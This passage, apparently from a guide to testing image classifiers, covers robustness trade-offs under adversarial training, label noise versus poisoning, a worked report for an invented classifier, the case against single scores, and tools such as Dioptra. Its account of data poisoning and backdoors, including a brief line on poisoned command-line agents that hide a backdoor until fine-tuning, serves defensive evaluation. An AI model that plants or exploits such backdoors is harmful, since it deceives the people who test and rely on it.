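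Photographs may not be like this. People can still recognise an animal after a small change to every pixel, which suggests that some rule does well on both normal and adversarial images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes an objection by Stutz and colleagues, who separate adversarial images that stay within the range of natural images from those that leave it. Errors on images that stay within the range are much like errors on any new picture, so fixing them need not reduce accuracy. Extra unlabelled data also improves the trade-off, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, so at least part of the loss seems to come from having too little data.

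*Robust Alignment* (2026) describes the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as inherent to adversarial training, but also cites theoretical work that doubts robustness must reduce accuracy, and tries to raise both scores. A method can beat earlier adversarial training on both and still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. This loss of clean accuracy is well established for current methods, but it is still an open question whether it is unavoidable on photographs.

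The size of the trade-off also depends on the budget. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of clean images and images attacked at several budgets, and varied the weight on clean images:

| Network | Weight on clean images | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Lower | 92.08% | 86.44% | 80.44% | 66.69% | 43.45% |
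| ResNet-18 | Higher | 92.77% | 87.01% | 80.58% | 66.83% | 44.85% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Lower | 94.19% | 88.98% | 82.62% | 69.40% | 48.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Higher | 94.56% | 88.49% | 82.32% | 68.87% | 46.63% |

Giving clean images more weight lowered the larger network's accuracy by 1.6 points at the largest attack budget but raised the smaller network's accuracy at every budget. Differences this small might change with another seed. However, the "robust accuracy" of one of these networks can range from 43% to 87% depending on the budget, so the figure can't be interpreted unless the budget is reported with it.

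Adversarial training also overfits more than ordinary training. When Bennouna and colleagues trained a network against changes of 8/255, its error under attack rose from a low of 46.8% to 53.9% by the 200th pass. The developers should therefore use validation data to choose which version to release, and the tester should attack that exact version.

### Bad labels and attacks together

Bennouna and colleagues also tested combinations of problems. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the data or a random quarter of it, sometimes changed 10% of the labels, and sometimes attacked the test images. They call the label changes poisoning, but they picked the images and the new labels at random, so the changes are noise. The attack was PGD with ten steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual limit. The table gives the average error over ten trials:

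| Training method | All data, no attack | All data, attack | Quarter of data, noisy labels, no attack | Quarter of data, attack | Quarter of data, noisy labels, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4% | 35.4% | 28.8% | 43.9% | 52.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 10.6% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| Voting over subsets | 15.6% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| PGD and voting | 18.6% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 47.1% | 45.2% |
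| Holistic robust | 9.0% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 33.0% | 36.6% |

With a quarter of the data, noisy labels raised the adversarially trained network's error under attack from 33.8% to 40.6%. A tester who attacked only models trained on clean labels would have missed this 6.8-point increase. With noisy labels, adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary training on normal inputs but much better on adversarial ones.

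Under all three problems, adding voting to adversarial training raised the error from 40.6% to 45.2%. Voting trains each classifier on a small part of the data, which hurts more when only a quarter of the data is available. Developers who add a second defence should rerun the tests that the first one passed.

The last row is the researchers' own method. Like adversarial training, it attacks each training image, but it also gives extra weight to the images with the highest losses. One setting limits the share of training examples that somebody may have replaced, and another accounts for the training set being a random sample. If both are zero, the method is adversarial training. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the loss they minimise is at least as high as the test loss under attack, as long as the corruption stays within the limits. The proof assumes that training finds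 the worst change to each image, but they approximate that change with PGD, so the bound isn't strictly guaranteed for the trained networks.

The method had the lowest error in every column, although special cases of it tied in two. These results cover random label errors and a weak attack, so they provide little evidence about deliberately poisoned data or an adaptive attacker. The table also omits the error with a quarter of the data, correct labels and no attack, so we can't tell how much of the 28.8% comes from the wrong labels and how much from the smaller training set.

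#### When a small gap is a bad sign

In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) combined adversarial training with real poisoning attacks that make tiny changes to training images so that the trained model loses its robustness. On CIFAR-100, stronger poison lowered robust test accuracy but narrowed the generalisation gap on poisoned data.

A model trained on poisoned images can do about as well on test images from the same collection as on its training images, but much worse on customers' pictures. One explanation is that the poison adds easy-to-learn patterns to the whole collection, and customers' pictures don't have them. For example, a model's error under attack might be 30% on poisoned training images, 33% on poisoned test images and 70% on clean ones. A developer who split the poisoned collection into a training set and a test set would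 see only the three-point gap and might think the model generalised well. At least one test set should come from a source that the attacker couldn't change.

A backdoor can stay hidden until fine-tuning, as it did in the poisoned command-line agents, so the tester has to run the combined test on the finished product.

Robustness can also interact with accidents that the grid doesn't cover, such as hardware faults. Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, simulated these faults by forcing parts of a network to zero. They concluded that adversarial training lowered fault tolerance because it increased overfitting. However, their main measure of fault tolerance was the gap between training and test accuracy, which is also a measure of overfitting, so their conclusion is partly circular.

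### A completed report

The report on the invented classifier combines the figures from the separate tests, on the assumption that the developers used the same training procedure throughout. If they had used ordinary training for the noise test and adversarial training for the attacks, the rows would describe two different products.

| Training data | Test inputs | Result | Budget or noise | Sample | Kind of figure |
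|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Normal | 5.0% error | None | 10,000 images, one model | Estimate, 4.6–5.4% |
| Clean | Normal, night-time only | 10% error | None | 100 images, one model | Estimate, 4.9–17.6% |
| Clean | Shifted | Not run | – | – | – |
| Noisy | Normal | 8.2% error | 18% of labels wrong, spread evenly | 10,000 images, 15 models on five corrupted copies | Estimate, plus or minus 0.4 points |
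| Poisoned | Normal | 8.0% error | 500 labels changed | 10,000 images, one model | Lower bound on the worst case |
| Poisoned | Trigger added | 97.0% called "dog" (control: 1%) | 250 images and their labels changed | 9,000 images, one model and one control | Lower bound on the worst case |
| Clean | Adversarial | At least 49% error | 8 levels per brightness value, white-box | 10,000 images, three attacks | Lower bound |
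| Clean | Adversarial | At most 62% error | 8 levels per brightness value | 10,000 images, one verifier | Upper bound |
| Noisy or poisoned | Shifted | Not run | – | – | – |
| Noisy | Adversarial | Not run | – | – | – |

Rows for tests that the tester didn't run belong in the report, because a reader may otherwise assume that the model passed those tests. A developer who expects new kinds of phone next year can then see that nobody has measured the model's error on pictures from those phones.

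Changing 500 chosen labels raised the error to 8.0%, about the same level as 9,000 random mistakes did. On the noise curve, 500 random mistakes would add less than 0.2 points. The developers can therefore worry fairly little about careless labellers but should control who can edit the labels. Real labellers' mistakes would probably do more damage than random ones, though still far less than an attacker's changes.

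Unlike the adversarial error, the poisoning results have no proven upper bound. The backdoor's success rate is already close to 100%, but a more damaging choice of 500 labels could raise the overall error well above 8.0%. Each result comes from one poisoned model, while the 35-run plan would produce five models at each budget.

The report applies to one version of the model. The update that lowered the overall error to 4.5% needs its own report, because its night-time error doubled and nobody has searched for attacks on it.

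### Why one score would mislead

Averaging the four error rates to give a manager a single number can hide differences that matter to customers. A model with errors of 5.0% on normal inputs, 8.2% with noisy training data, 8.0% with changed labels and 49% on adversarial inputs has an average error of about 18%. A second model with errors of 16.0%, 17.0%, 18.0% and 19.2% has the same average. The first model sorts ordinary photos well, but attackers can easily fool it. The second gets about one in six ordinary photos wrong but hardly gets worse under attack.

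The tester can also change the average without changing the model. With an attack budget of 2 brightness levels, the adversarial error is 13% and the average falls to about 9%. With 16 levels, the adversarial error is 87% and the average rises to about 27%. A better attack at the same budget would also raise the average. The adversarial figure is a lower bound and the normal figure is an estimate, so averaging them doesn't produce a meaningful estimate.

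It is safer to set an error limit for each row before testing, and require the model to meet every limit, than to average the errors weighted by how often each condition occurs. If 1% of inputs were attacks, the weighted average would be 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 49%, or about 5.4%. But the share of attacks may rise well above 1% once an attacker finds a method that works, and a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

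### What software can automate

Even a modest plan produces hundreds of results. NIST's *Motivation*, part of the documentation for its test platform Dioptra, describes a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defences, model designs and datasets. Five attacks, four defences, three designs and two datasets already make 120 combinations.

Dioptra is free software for running and recording such experiments. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described it as a way to test security with different datasets, models, attacks and defences. NIST's *Dioptra Overview* now describes its purpose more broadly, as assessing whether AI models are trustworthy.

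The user writes each step, such as preparing the data or training the model, as a Python function and links the steps into a workflow. Dioptra then manages the job queue, stores the outputs, handles software dependencies and checks that the steps fit together, according to NIST's *Workflow Architecture*. For the 35-run plan, the tester could write one workflow with the noise rate, poison budget and seed as parameters, and run it 35 times. Dioptra also takes snapshots of what each experiment used and keeps its full history (NIST's *Dioptra*, release 1.1.0 page), so a colleague could rerun an experiment with a surprising result a year later.

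The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a Python library of attacks and defences. Its attacks include PGD, AutoAttack, Square Attack and poisoning attacks, and its defences include adversarial training, randomised smoothing and voting over subsets. It can also average gradients over random changes to an image, which helps attacks against randomised defences. Dioptra can import existing Python packages, so a tester can use the two together.

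The toolbox lists more than 50 attacks on test inputs, though some are the same attack implemented for different software. Running them all on 35 models would take more than 1,750 tests, and many wouldn't fit the threat model. An attack on speech recognition is no use against an image classifier, and an attacker who can only put a sticker on a wall can't use PGD to alter the camera's pixels.

The tester has to decide who the attacker is, what he may change and which failures matter, because neither tool can automate those decisions. The tester also has to check that the added noise resembles real mistakes, that the altered images keep their original labels and that the attack suits the defence. For example, if the defence rounds brightness values and the tester runs standard PGD, Dioptra will record the same 94% accuracy on every run, even though an adaptive attack would find many more errors.
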